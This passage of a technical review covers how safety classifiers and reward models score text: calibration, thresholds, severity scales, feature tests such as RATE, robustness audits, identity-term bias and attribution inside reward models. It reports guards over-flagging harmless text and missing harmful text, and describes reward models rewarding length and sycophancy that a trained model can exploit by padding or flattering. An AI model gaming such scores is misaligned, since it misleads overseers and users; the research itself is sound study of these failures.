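In the broadest comparison, Hu (2026, *Safety-Flag*) tested six general-purpose language models and four guards on the same items from seven public benchmarks. Each contributed about 200 items, roughly half harmful. For the guards, Hu left out a benchmark of everyday moral judgements because their content rules don't cover immoral behaviour in general. The guards' average ECE was 0.13 on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged an average of 32.9% of harmless items, and all four guards flagged fewer.

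Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's content rules cover only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories. A low score can therefore be correct under ShieldGemma's rules and still count as a miss. ShieldGemma's misses seem to include both errors of judgement and disagreements about what "harmful" covers.

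Hu also found that a model can have a relatively low calibration error and still make many mistakes. Among the five general-purpose models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but it missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items. Its ECE was 0.030 on the harmful items alone and 0.730 on the harmless ones, so a developer who tested it only on harmful texts would have concluded that its confidence was very well calibrated.

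Every general-purpose model was overconfident, and a simple correction removed most of the calibration error. Hu divided each model's log-odds by a constant, the temperature, chosen on half of the items and tested on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. A score of 0.98, which has log-odds of 3.89, becomes 0.81 with a temperature of 2.7 and 0.61 with a temperature of 9.0. The correction cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict or the order of the items by confidence, so a developer can make a score much more accurate as a probability without giving the model any new information about the text.

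The phrase "the model's confidence" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a rating the model generates or the probability of its answer. Hu measured both for the general-purpose models, asking them to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. The stated confidence had a lower ECE for every model (0.189 against 0.368 for Llama), but the answer probabilities were better at identifying wrong verdicts, which is useful if a service sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. Removing the least confident half of the items lowered Gemma-2-9B's error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo's was still 24.7%.

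*CorrectGuard* (2026) separates confidence from the harm score and uses a second model to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict is correct. With Qwen3Guard as the guard, a service could accept about 36% of verdicts without review if it tolerated a 10% error rate among them. A text like the insult would ideally get a high harm score and a high estimate of correctness, while the train message might get a middling value for both.

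All of these figures depend on the mix of texts in the test. Hu balanced the harmful and harmless items so that a model couldn't do well by flagging everything, but real traffic is rarely half harmful. For one benchmark, ToxiGen, people had rated each text's toxicity from 1 to 5, and Hu left out the texts rated 3. This gives clean labels but removes many of the texts for which a score near 0.62 would be most appropriate.

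### Scores that pile up at the ends

Two guards can be about equally accurate even though one gives a much less informative score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two guards for assistants that handle images as well as text. Na's own ResponseGuard computes a probability of harm in a single pass, while the other guard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The paper measures accuracy with F1, which combines the share of harmful texts a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On harmful responses, F1 was 77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for the reasoning guard. On harmful requests, the reasoning guard was ahead, 78.7 to 75.9.

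ResponseGuard's expected calibration error was 4.3%, or 1.5% after a temperature correction. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1, probably because the written reasoning usually ends in a conclusion, which leaves little uncertainty about the verdict word that follows.

The loss shows up when a service can tolerate very few false alarms. Suppose 3% of harmless texts score 1.0 and the service wants to block at most 1% of harmless texts. Any threshold that catches the harmful texts scoring 1.0 will also block that 3%, which exceeds the limit. Na found that with a limit of 1% false alarms, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful texts.

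Running the reasoning several times and counting the verdicts would also give a score near 0 or 1 for most inputs. In Na's repeated runs, two runs on the same input disagreed only 2.5% of the time for text and 7.8% for images. Na tested only one reasoning guard, and it differed from ResponseGuard in its underlying model and training objective as well as in the reasoning. The result is good evidence that a 0.99 from that guard doesn't mean a 99% chance of harm, but weaker evidence about reasoning guards in general.

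LLaDA-Guard's scores were also better calibrated than those of guards that predict a verdict word. Its average ECE was 0.0875 on benchmarks it wasn't trained on, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, and *Safety Reconstructed* reports that it gave fewer wrong verdicts with confidence above 90%. The three studies used different texts and labels, so these numbers aren't a fair comparison of LLaDA-Guard and ResponseGuard.

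The same tests show how much a fixed threshold can matter. Qwen3Guard ranked harmful texts above harmless ones slightly better than LLaDA-Guard did, averaging 94.1 against 92.7 on a measure that covers all possible thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, however, its F1 was lower, 82.8 against 84.9. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user requests, its F1 was 68.9 against 77.6 even though it again ranked the requests better, so 0.5 was a poor threshold for its scores.

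### What a threshold adds

Suppose that 0.62 really is the probability that answer A is harmful. Whether to block it still depends on how bad each type of mistake would be. If p is the probability of harm, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, where C_F is the cost of blocking a harmless text. Allowing has an expected cost of p × C_M, where C_M is the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking is the cheaper option when p is above this threshold:

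t = C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Two services can agree on an answer's score and reasonably disagree about whether to block it, because the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If blocking a harmless answer is as bad as letting a harmful one through, the threshold is 0.5, and the service should block answer A. If withholding correct emergency advice is twice as bad as letting a harmful answer through, the threshold rises to 0.67, and the service should show answer A. If letting a harmful answer through is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold falls to 0.09.

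The relative seriousness of misses and false alarms also affects which model to use. Hu calculates a model's weighted error as (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss, where π is the share of texts that are harmful, FA and Miss are the rates of the two errors, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo has a false-alarm rate of 0.098 and a miss rate of 0.541, while Gemma's rates are 0.272 and 0.075. If 5% of texts are harmful and both errors are equally bad, the weighted error is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.26 for Gemma. If misses are ten times as bad, it is 0.36 for OLMo and 0.30 for Gemma, which makes Gemma the better choice.

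Developers often choose a threshold without discussing how bad each kind of error would be. Fatehkia and colleagues needed a threshold for ShieldGemma to compare it with guards that only output "safe" or "unsafe". They picked the values that gave the highest F1 on the benchmarks' training data, which were 0.14 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.17 for the 9-billion-parameter one. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that the F1 of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 peaked at thresholds around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. The customary 0.5 therefore made both guards look weaker than they are.

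Maximising F1 favours low thresholds even when a score is well calibrated, so it can mean blocking a text that is only 17% likely to be harmful. F1 equals 2 × TP / (P + B), where TP is the number of harmful texts blocked, P is the total number of harmful texts, and B is the number of texts blocked. Blocking one more text, with probability p of being harmful, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. That raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best threshold for a calibrated score is therefore half of the highest achievable F1, so it is never above 0.5.

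ShieldGemma 9B averaged an F1 of 0.66 on the test benchmarks. If it did about as well on the training data, the best threshold for a calibrated score would have been about 0.33, half the F1. Fatehkia and colleagues found a best threshold of 0.17. This suggests that ShieldGemma's scores run low on these benchmarks, where perhaps a third of the texts it scores at 0.17 would be labeled harmful. ShieldGemma's content rules are narrower than the benchmarks', which would explain at least some of the gap.

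Choosing a threshold by F1 still amounts to a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody makes that judgement deliberately. F1 doesn't count harmless texts that are correctly let through, and the threshold that maximises F1 depends on how well the guard performs and how common harm is in the data, neither of which has much to do with how bad it is to withhold emergency advice.

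Using a single threshold for all texts also treats every miss as equally harmful, whether the text is the insult or the water question. One remedy is to set thresholds by category. *PGuard* (2026) sets them separately for each guard and type of risk, with values from 10% to over 90%. The same score of 0.62 would be high enough to block a text in some categories and well below the threshold in others.

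### When the content rules change

A service that has decided how bad each kind of error is still needs to decide what counts as harmful. *FlexGuard* gives the example of adult sexual content made with consent, which X permits if the poster labels it properly and some Reddit communities prohibit. The content and any effect it might have on a viewer are the same in both places. Two classifiers trained on the two sets of rules should give it very different scores, and both could be perfectly calibrated.

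The labels in Hu's benchmarks vary in a similar way. One benchmark marks any immoral action for flagging, another marks any toxic statement in a dialogue, and a third marks any response that falls under one of 14 harms. A confession of cheating at cards that contains no rude words would presumably count as harmful in the first benchmark but not in the second.

A severity scale is meant to make one classifier work under several sets of rules. FlexGuard scores a text from 0 to 100, and the service using it picks a threshold of 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate or 60 for loose. A text that scores 45 counts as unsafe in the first two settings and safe in the third. To test this, its developers built a benchmark of 4,000 items that people had sorted into five tiers, from benign to extreme. Only the benign tier counts as safe under strict moderation, while the lowest three tiers do under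 loose moderation.

Ordinary guards' scores worked poorly when the setting changed. Qwen3Guard's F1 on user requests was 83.0 in the strict setting and 67.1 in the loose one, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each. A guard trained only to separate safe from unsafe texts may score both a mild violation and an extreme one near the maximum, so a higher threshold doesn't reliably separate them. FlexGuard did better, with 84.0 in the strict setting and 78.3 in the loose one. A severity scale seems to help when two services object to the same things and differ only in how much they tolerate.

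The scale still depends on someone's rules, though. FlexGuard's training scores came from a language model that judged each text against a written severity guide. The researchers then adjusted the scores to match the source datasets' safe or unsafe labels, squeezing those of safe texts into the range from 0 to 40 and those of unsafe texts into the range from 40 to 100. A text that the judge placed at 50 ended up at 20 if the dataset called it safe and at 70 if the dataset called it unsafe. The datasets' content rules thus helped determine the supposed severity. *FlexGuard* describes its tiers as a tool for controlled testing, not as universal standards.

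People also apply severity scales differently. Fatehkia and colleagues had three trained raters score responses from 1 to 5 under each of four sets of rules. On average, a rater differed from the mean of the other two by 0.71 points for rules about regional culture, 0.75 for respecting vegan diets, 0.88 for medical advice and 1.06 for content suitable for children under 13. One point is a quarter of the scale's range and would often move a text from one tier to the next.

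The larger problem is that services can disagree about which of two texts is worse. A health service might allow answers about drug doses and block mockery, while a comedy forum does the reverse. A single severity score would have to rank mockery above drug doses for the health service and below them for the forum, so no choice of thresholds can satisfy both.

Separate scales for different categories of harm would solve that case, but the same conflict can arise within a category. Under Llama Guard's self-harm rule, even a supportive reply needs a link to health resources. Another service might allow a supportive reply without the link but prohibit any mention of a dangerous dose, even with emergency advice. The two services would rank answer A and the supportive reply in opposite orders of self-harm risk.

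Fatehkia and colleagues avoid a common scale by training a filter with a separate output for each of 17 rules, so a service can set its own threshold or weight for each one. A response is counted as fully complying with any rule that is irrelevant to it. Answer A might get 2 out of 5 under the rule on medical advice and 5 under the rule on vegan diets, and the service would have to decide how much each rule matters.

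## Which features of a text move the score

A reader cannot tell from a reward score of 2.1 or a harm score of 0.62 whether the dose, the emergency advice, the tone or the length of answer A produced it. After training, the score is a fixed function R(x, y) of the prompt x and the response y, and many texts share the same score. A version of answer A with a vaguer dose and a warmer tone might also get a reward score of 2.1.

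Researchers therefore have to compare texts. A feature (here a property of the text, such as its length, not a pattern inside the network) matters to the score if changing that feature alone changes the score. If adding a second emergency number raised answer A from 2.1 to 2.4, the effect on that answer would be 0.3. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define a feature's effect on a reward model as the average of such differences:

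average effect = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Y(1) and Y(0) are otherwise identical versions of one response, with and without the feature. A feature can matter even if its average effect on the score is zero, because it might raise half of the scores by 0.3 and lower the other half by 0.3.

Some features make a response good, and others only tend to occur with them in the training data. Answer A is good because it gives a correct dose and sound emergency advice. People who know a subject may also write longer answers, but length doesn't make a dose correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the ones annotators chose, so a network can reduce its training loss by rewarding length. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that preference labels leave out the annotator's reasons, so a choice of answer A over the refusal fits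 both a rule that rewards correct doses and one that rewards length.

These two kinds of feature sometimes overlap. For example, numbered steps might help a frightened person act faster, in which case the formatting is part of what makes the answer good.

### Editing one feature at a time

The most direct test is to edit a response and score it again. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. The models tested, including reward models and language models acting as judges, preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. People may also prefer structure, so the researchers compared the models' choices with those of human raters. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across all the features, and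 in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness.

An edit can mislead if it changes two features at once. Reber and colleagues constructed a case where starting a film review with a vowel almost certainly had no effect on its score. They then added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model should give a review a lower score for typos, but not for its first letter. A researcher who compared the average scores of the two groups would nevertheless conclude that the model penalises opening vowels.

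Asking GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it began with a consonant didn't isolate the effect of the first letter, because GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite. Starting with a vowel therefore appears to lower the score by 2.0, but the whole difference is presumably due to the typos.

RATE's solution is to rewrite the text a second time. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that starts with a vowel, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, since neither contains typos. If Re(y, w) is a rewrite of response y that sets the feature to w, the estimate for a response that has the feature is:

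R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a response that lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. As Reber and colleagues put typos in a larger share of the words, the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages became more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero.

RATE provably works under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature. If the rewriter made the tone graver when adding emergency advice and lighter when removing it, RATE would count the effect of tone as an effect of the advice. The second is that the unintended changes affect the score by the same amount whatever the rest of the text is like. If the rewriter corrects typos, and typos lower the score more in long answers than in short ones, RATE will measure the effect of length on the scores of typo-free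 answers, which may differ from its effect on the scores of the originals.

### Length and agreement

Using RATE, Reber and colleagues found that length had much smaller effects on the scores of several leading reward models than a simple comparison of averages suggested. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also examined a model designed to correct several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. The improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the newer model may have begun to penalise complexity.

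The effect of length also depends on what the extra words contain. Redundant phrases and relevant detail both lengthen an answer, but an annotator would probably welcome only the relevant detail. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that changing the rewriter's instruction changes the feature being tested, so two studies of "length" may be measuring different things.

In mathematics, by contrast, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that standard reward models gave clearly lower scores to longer solutions. But this result is from averaging the scores of existing solutions by length, and harder problems usually need longer solutions, so some of the drop could be due to difficulty.

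A response can score higher because it agrees with the user, a feature that depends on both the prompt and the response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adds a suggested answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to the user's message and checks which response the reward model then scores higher. All five reward models tested were biased towards agreement, though the four newer ones much less than the older one. If the person asking about paracetamol had guessed a dose far too high, a response confirming the guess could score higher just for agreeing.

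Written rules against flattery don't necessarily stop a reward model from rewarding it. *From Constitutions to Control* describes a reward model that rates responses on a list of named behaviours and gives each behaviour a coefficient, so anyone can see what it rewards. The researchers fitted one such model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google language model, which had judged responses under the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude. That constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the coefficient for sycophancy was positive, so sycophancy raised the score. The researchers could correct this by forcing the coefficients of undesirable behaviours to be zero or below, but only for behaviours on the list.

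### Every one-word answer

Controlled edits test only the features a researcher thinks of. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead scored every possible single-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used ten open reward models, including the Skywork and ArmoRM models that Nadaf analyzed. Models built on Gemma have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Llama 3, Meta's language model, have about 128,000.

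Two of the reward models came from the same developer but were built on different language models. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.59, and the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36. The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while many of the Llama-based model's lowest scores went to fragments of computer code.

The published rankings also include words that differ only in capitalization. The Llama model scored "love" at 2.28, "Love" at 2.67 and "LOVE" at 3.25. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.97 gap between "love" and "LOVE" predicts that 72% of annotators would choose "LOVE". But "freedom" scored slightly higher than "Freedom", so the effect of a capital letter depends on the word. The Gemma model gave "killers", "massacres" and "prostitutes" exactly the same score, −9.312, although a person would have very different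 reasons for rejecting each.

Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using 1.8 million choices that 12,515 users of a website had made between pairs of items from Wikipedia, such as "Sliced bread" and "Bike lane". They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the users. Ignoring ties, this means two models would order about 78% of pairs the same way, and a model and the users about 65%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. A developer who replaces one reward model with another of similar benchmark accuracy may therefore get quite different scores on unusual inputs.

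The wording of the prompt affected how strongly scores varied with the sentiment of the answer. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. When it asked for the worst thing, scores in five of the ten changed more steeply among negative words. "Depends" and "impossible" scored well as answers to both prompts, so asking for the worst thing did not simply reverse the scores. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators only which response is better may leave reward models less able to tell bad responses apart, but they didn't test this by training models on both questions.

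Common words also tended to score higher. For the prompt about the "best" thing, this was true of all ten models, but the effect was significant in only two after the researchers controlled for sentiment. For the "worst" thing, it was significant in eight. The evidence that reward models generally score familiar words higher is therefore mixed. It also comes from comparing different words, not from changing a word's frequency alone.

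The most worrying results concern identity groups. The website's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The Llama model from the matched pair gave "homosexuals" a lower score than "jihadists" as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. These scores could mean that the models rate the groups negatively or that they penalize any mention of them. A search for low-scoring sequences of two or three tokens gives some support to the second explanation. In the matched Gemma model, sequences containing "Jews" were among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompts, although those sequences also contained bits of code, which score badly anyway.

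Christian and colleagues think the models learn to penalize identity terms because those terms appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that annotators reject. This is plausible, but poor documentation of the training data makes it hard to check. The human ranking is an imperfect standard, since the website's users volunteered and don't represent the public. Still, a large penalty for naming a group is hard to defend as a measure of how good an answer is.

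### Values from the base model

Pretraining, as well as preference data, can produce these differences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) returned to the contrast between "love" and "freedom", using lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to others. Across 27 positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 negative prompts.

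The original Llama and Gemma language models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they assigned to these words, before any reward-model training. The researchers then trained their own reward models from both, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed open. With a second dataset, it took around 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, from Alibaba, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

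A feature can therefore raise a score even if no annotator ever rewarded it. This is probably most common for inputs that the training comparisons hardly cover, such as one-word answers to big questions, because the data do little to correct what the reward model inherited from its base model. It is doubtful that a difference in score predicts annotators' choices at all on such inputs.

### Consistency in mathematics

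A reward model's score should also depend on the question, since the same answer can be right for one question and wrong for another. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that score solutions to math problems. They collected 32 solutions per question, altered the input in several ways, and measured how far each score moved in either direction.

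Deleting the question moved the scores least. Deleting half of the solution's steps usually moved them more, and deleting everything except the final answer moved them more than any other deletion. Changing the numbers in the question moved the scores more than deleting the question did, and attaching a different question had an effect between those two.

Reward models could also pick good solutions without seeing the question. A language model with 7 billion parameters averaged 64.4% on four benchmarks without a reward model. The average rose to 66.5% when a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, and to 66.1% when it did so without seeing the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent and complete, and whether it matches the question if there is one, without really working out what the question requires.

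A good judge would do some of this. If the numbers in the question change, a previously correct solution becomes wrong and its score should fall. Solutions also tend to restate the numbers they start from, so a reward model can check much of the reasoning without the question. The result for mismatched questions is harder to justify, because the scores moved less even though a solution to a different problem is at least as wrong as one with outdated numbers.

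These experiments cover only mathematics, but the same weakness could matter for answer A. If the user had asked about a small child, the adult dose would be dangerous. A reward model that checks consistency might detect the mismatch if the answer includes "for an adult", but fail to detect it if the answer gives only a number.

### Edits that shouldn't change the choice

Zang and colleagues' Reward Auditor tests whether reward models keep their preferences when the text changes in ways that should be irrelevant. For each pair of responses, it calculates the predicted probability that annotators choose the better one, before and after an edit. Answer A scores 1.5 higher than answer B, which gives a probability of 0.82. If a stray username after the user's question narrowed the gap to 1.2, the probability would fall to 0.77. Answer A would still score higher, so an ordinary accuracy test would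 show no change.

The method divides the average fall by the standard deviation of the falls to get an effect size, so a small but consistent fall can have a larger effect size than a big but erratic one. For example, an average fall of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an effect size of 0.4. To check that the result isn't due to chance, the method randomly flips the signs of the individual changes many times. If the edit had no systematic effect, rises and falls would be equally likely, and the flipped data would often look as extreme as the real data. If only 4 of 999 random flips produce a result that extreme, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. Zang and colleagues also adjust for the number of tests, since some would otherwise look significant by chance.

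They applied ten edits to 26 reward models. Five affected the prompt, including typos, extra spaces and an irrelevant web link. The other five affected the responses. Results for four of the edits on ordinary chat were:

| Edit | Models with a significant fall | Effect size, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Effect size, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random username after the prompt | 12 of 26 | 0.17 | 0.06 (not significant) |
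| Longer responses | 4 of 26 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Synonyms in the responses | 20 of 26 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Responses in another language | 22 of 26 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Twenty-two of the 26 models had a significant fall for at least one edit. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

Zang and colleagues infer that many reward models rely on surface wording more than on meaning. The username result is strong evidence of a problem like this, because a random username has no bearing on which response is better. The synonym and translation results are more ambiguous, since a clumsy synonym or a poor translation can blur a real difference between two responses. The result for longer responses doesn't show that the models ignore length, because the audit edits both responses in each pair. A model that added a point for every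 hundred words could pass if both grew by the same amount.

The falls seem to affect training. Zang and colleagues took five reward models with small falls and five with large ones, and used each to train two assistants, one on ordinary data and one on edited data. The larger a reward model's falls, the worse the assistant trained on edited data did against the one trained on ordinary data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation is probably weaker among reward models in general, because these were chosen from the two extremes.

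### Identity terms and missing slurs

For harm classifiers, the name of a group is one of the easier features to change alone. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) takes hateful sentence templates from the HateCheck test and changes only the target, across seven protected groups. Every version counts as hateful, so the verdict should stay the same. Four large language models served as the classifiers, and changing the group reversed the verdict for 10.5% of the hateful templates with Hy4, 6.2% with DeepSeek, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax.

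Hy4, DeepSeek and GLM missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3, 4.4 and 1.6 percentage points respectively. The differences for all other combinations of group and model could have been due to chance. Classifiers are usually criticized for the opposite error, flagging harmless texts because they mention a minority. Both problems can exist, and a test that uses only harmless sentences would not detect the missed hateful statements.

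In one of Hu's examples, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. In another, OLMo-2-7B did not flag a statement with no slurs or swear words that said disabled children should be kept out of public schools. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B did flag it.

These examples don't show that the models react to identity terms and slurs rather than meaning. Llama flagged most harmless items of every kind, so it might have flagged the first sentence without any mention of identity, and OLMo often missed harmful ones. To show that the identity term made the difference, someone would have to change it and score the sentence again. Hu reports no error rates by group, and the examples involve general-purpose models rather than dedicated guards.

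A model's verdict sometimes depends on how the answer options are labelled, as well as on the text being judged. Hu asked the models to choose between option A, flag, and option B, don't flag, and then swapped the letters in tests of four models on three benchmarks. In 4 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, all involving Gemma or OLMo, the swap changed whether the model leaned towards false alarms or towards misses.

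### When a correlated feature is a fair guide

A score can reasonably depend on a feature that merely accompanies quality or harm. Suppose 70% of the messages that mention chlorine gas are harmful, both in the training data and on the service that uses the classifier. A classifier that raises its score for the phrase will predict harm better than one that doesn't, especially if the writer's intent is hard to detect. Longer answers to medical questions may likewise contain more of what the user needs. Such correlations are useful evidence for someone who only wants to make predictions about similar texts.

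It is less useful when better evidence is available. Once a pharmacist has checked that the dose in answer A is correct, the answer's length adds no evidence about whether it is correct. If a message about chlorine gas comes from a pool owner asking which cleaning products not to mix, the 70% figure no longer applies.

*HaloGuard 1.0* addresses this problem by pairing each harmful training prompt with a harmless one that has the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, so the phrase "chlorine gas" can't separate the two. The paper claims that intent is then the only thing the classifier can use. That seems too strong, because a text expresses intent through words, and the rewriting may change other features, as happened with RATE's typos. If most of the harmless versions mentioned a job or a school lesson, the classifier could learn to treat those phrases as signs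 of a harmless request, and anyone can add them to a harmful one.

The correlation can also fail when the data change. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) contaminates part of a preference dataset so that a flattering phrase strongly predicts which response is labeled better but is not a reliable sign of quality. In tests that included flattering but wrong answers, a standard Bradley-Terry model generally had the lowest accuracy on the natural examples of the models compared, particularly when the contamination was heavy.

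The correlation between a feature and quality is especially fragile when someone can produce the feature without the quality. A language model trained for high scores can do this by padding its answers. Correcting for one feature may not be enough, because reward models rely on several that overlap. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting for length is most likely to push the model toward sycophancy and expressed confidence instead. Answer A might then get shorter and sound more certain about the dose without being more accurate.

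## How the score is computed inside the model

Editing answer A can show, for example, that its score depends on its length, but it can't show how the network computes the score of 2.1 from the text. To learn how, researchers need a model with public weights, so they can read and change the numbers inside it while it processes a text. Reward models with a linear head are convenient because a single vector w, the reward direction, turns the final internal state into the score.

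### One contribution per component

Two components do the work of each layer, attention and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and both add their output to the token's vector. The final state h is therefore the last token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the components. The dot product of w with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so the score splits in the same way:

r = w·h₀ + (w·a₁ + w·m₁) + … + (w·a_L + w·m_L) + b

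Here h₀ is the starting vector, a₁ and m₁ are the outputs of the first layer's attention component and MLP, and L is the number of layers. A model with 32 layers has 64 components, so its score is the sum of 65 contributions plus the constant b. Attribution means dividing a score into contributions.

If the earlier toy model with three-number vectors had one layer, the split for answer A might look like this:

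| Part | Vector it adds | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (0.1, 0, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| Attention | (0.5, −0.5, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| MLP | (0.8, 0, 1.2) | 1.4 |
| Constant b | – | 0.1 |
| Total | (1.4, −0.5, 2.0) | 2.1 |

Real models usually rescale the final vector before applying the head, by an amount that depends on the whole vector. Nadaf, whose software library *reward-lens* computes these splits, treats the rescaling as part of w. The contributions still add up for any one text, but a component that makes the vector longer also shrinks every other component's contribution.

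Adding the contributions in order gives a running total. After each layer, this total is the score the head would give if the network stopped there. In the table it goes from 0.3 (the starting vector plus b) to 0.7 and then 2.1. For a pair of responses, Nadaf tracks the gap between their running totals and records how far through the network the gap first reaches half its final size. The final gap between answers A and B is 1.5, so the preference would count as formed at the layer where the gap first reaches 0.75.

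Nadaf measured this in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs for each from the public test RewardBench (200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity). In Skywork, preferences formed late, on average 90% to 93% of the way through the model depending on the type of pair, or around the 29th of 32 layers. ArmoRM's averages ranged from 64% to 78% and varied much more from pair to pair. In both models, for each type of pair that Nadaf lists, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs.

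The depth of formation shows when information reaches the reward direction w, which may be well after Skywork has extracted it from the text. The running total includes only what already lies along w. An early layer could detect that the dose in answer A is correct and store this along another direction, and a late MLP could then move it onto w. These results therefore leave open whether Skywork identifies the better response before the end.

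### ArmoRM's 19 objectives

In ArmoRM, a component called the gate sets the weight g of each of the 19 objectives according to the prompt x:

r = g₁(x)(w₁·h) + … + g₁₉(x)(w₁₉·h)

Every prompt therefore has its own reward direction, the weighted sum of the 19 vectors.

The gate can change which answer scores higher. In a simplified version with two objectives, information and protection, suppose answer A gets 3 for information and 1 for protection, and answer B gets 1 and 3. If the gate weights the objectives 0.7 and 0.3 for a neutral question about doses, A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.6. If it weights them 0.3 and 0.7 because the user sounds distressed, A scores 1.6 and B scores 2.4.

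By default, Nadaf's library uses the plain average of the 19 directions. In the simplified example, that would give both answers a score of 2.0, whereas the real model would not score them equally with either set of weights. Nadaf considers the average a suitable approximation for aggregate results, but the attribution for a single ArmoRM score could be very inaccurate.

Nadaf attributes the varying depth at which ArmoRM's score forms to the model's 19 objectives and gate, which is plausible. The important components also changed more with the type of pair in ArmoRM than in Skywork. For any two types, Nadaf listed the ten components that contributed most to each and divided the number on both lists by the number on either. This overlap ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 for Skywork and from 0.43 to 0.67 for ArmoRM.

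### What happens when a component is removed

Attribution measures what a component added to the score, but later components depend on the output of earlier ones, so removing a component may change the score by much more or less than the amount attributed to it. Suppose three components act in sequence on answer A. The first detects emergency advice but adds nothing along w. The second reads that signal and adds 2 points. The third also reads it, but adds 2 points only if the second hasn't. The rest of the network contributes 0.1, for a score of 2.1.

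| Component | Contribution | Fall in the score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| First: detects the advice | 0 | 2 |
| Second: adds 2 points | 2 | 0 |
| Third: backup | 0 | 0 |

Attribution credits only the second component, but removing it doesn't change the score because the third compensates. Removing the first component disables the other two. Removing the second and third together lowers the score by 2, a joint effect that a researcher who removes components one at a time would miss.

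Activation patching tests a component by replacing its output instead of deleting it. Nadaf runs the reward model on the preferred response and on the rejected one, copies one component's output from the second run into the first, and measures the change in the score. A large fall suggests that the preferred response's high score depended on that component's original output. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the component is enough to raise the rejected response's score.

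On a helpfulness pair, the MLPs in Skywork's last three layers contributed the most, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the MLPs in the first two layers changed the score by 30.3 and 11.5 points, though their contributions were unremarkable. On a correctness pair, patching attention components nearer the middle of the network changed the score the most.

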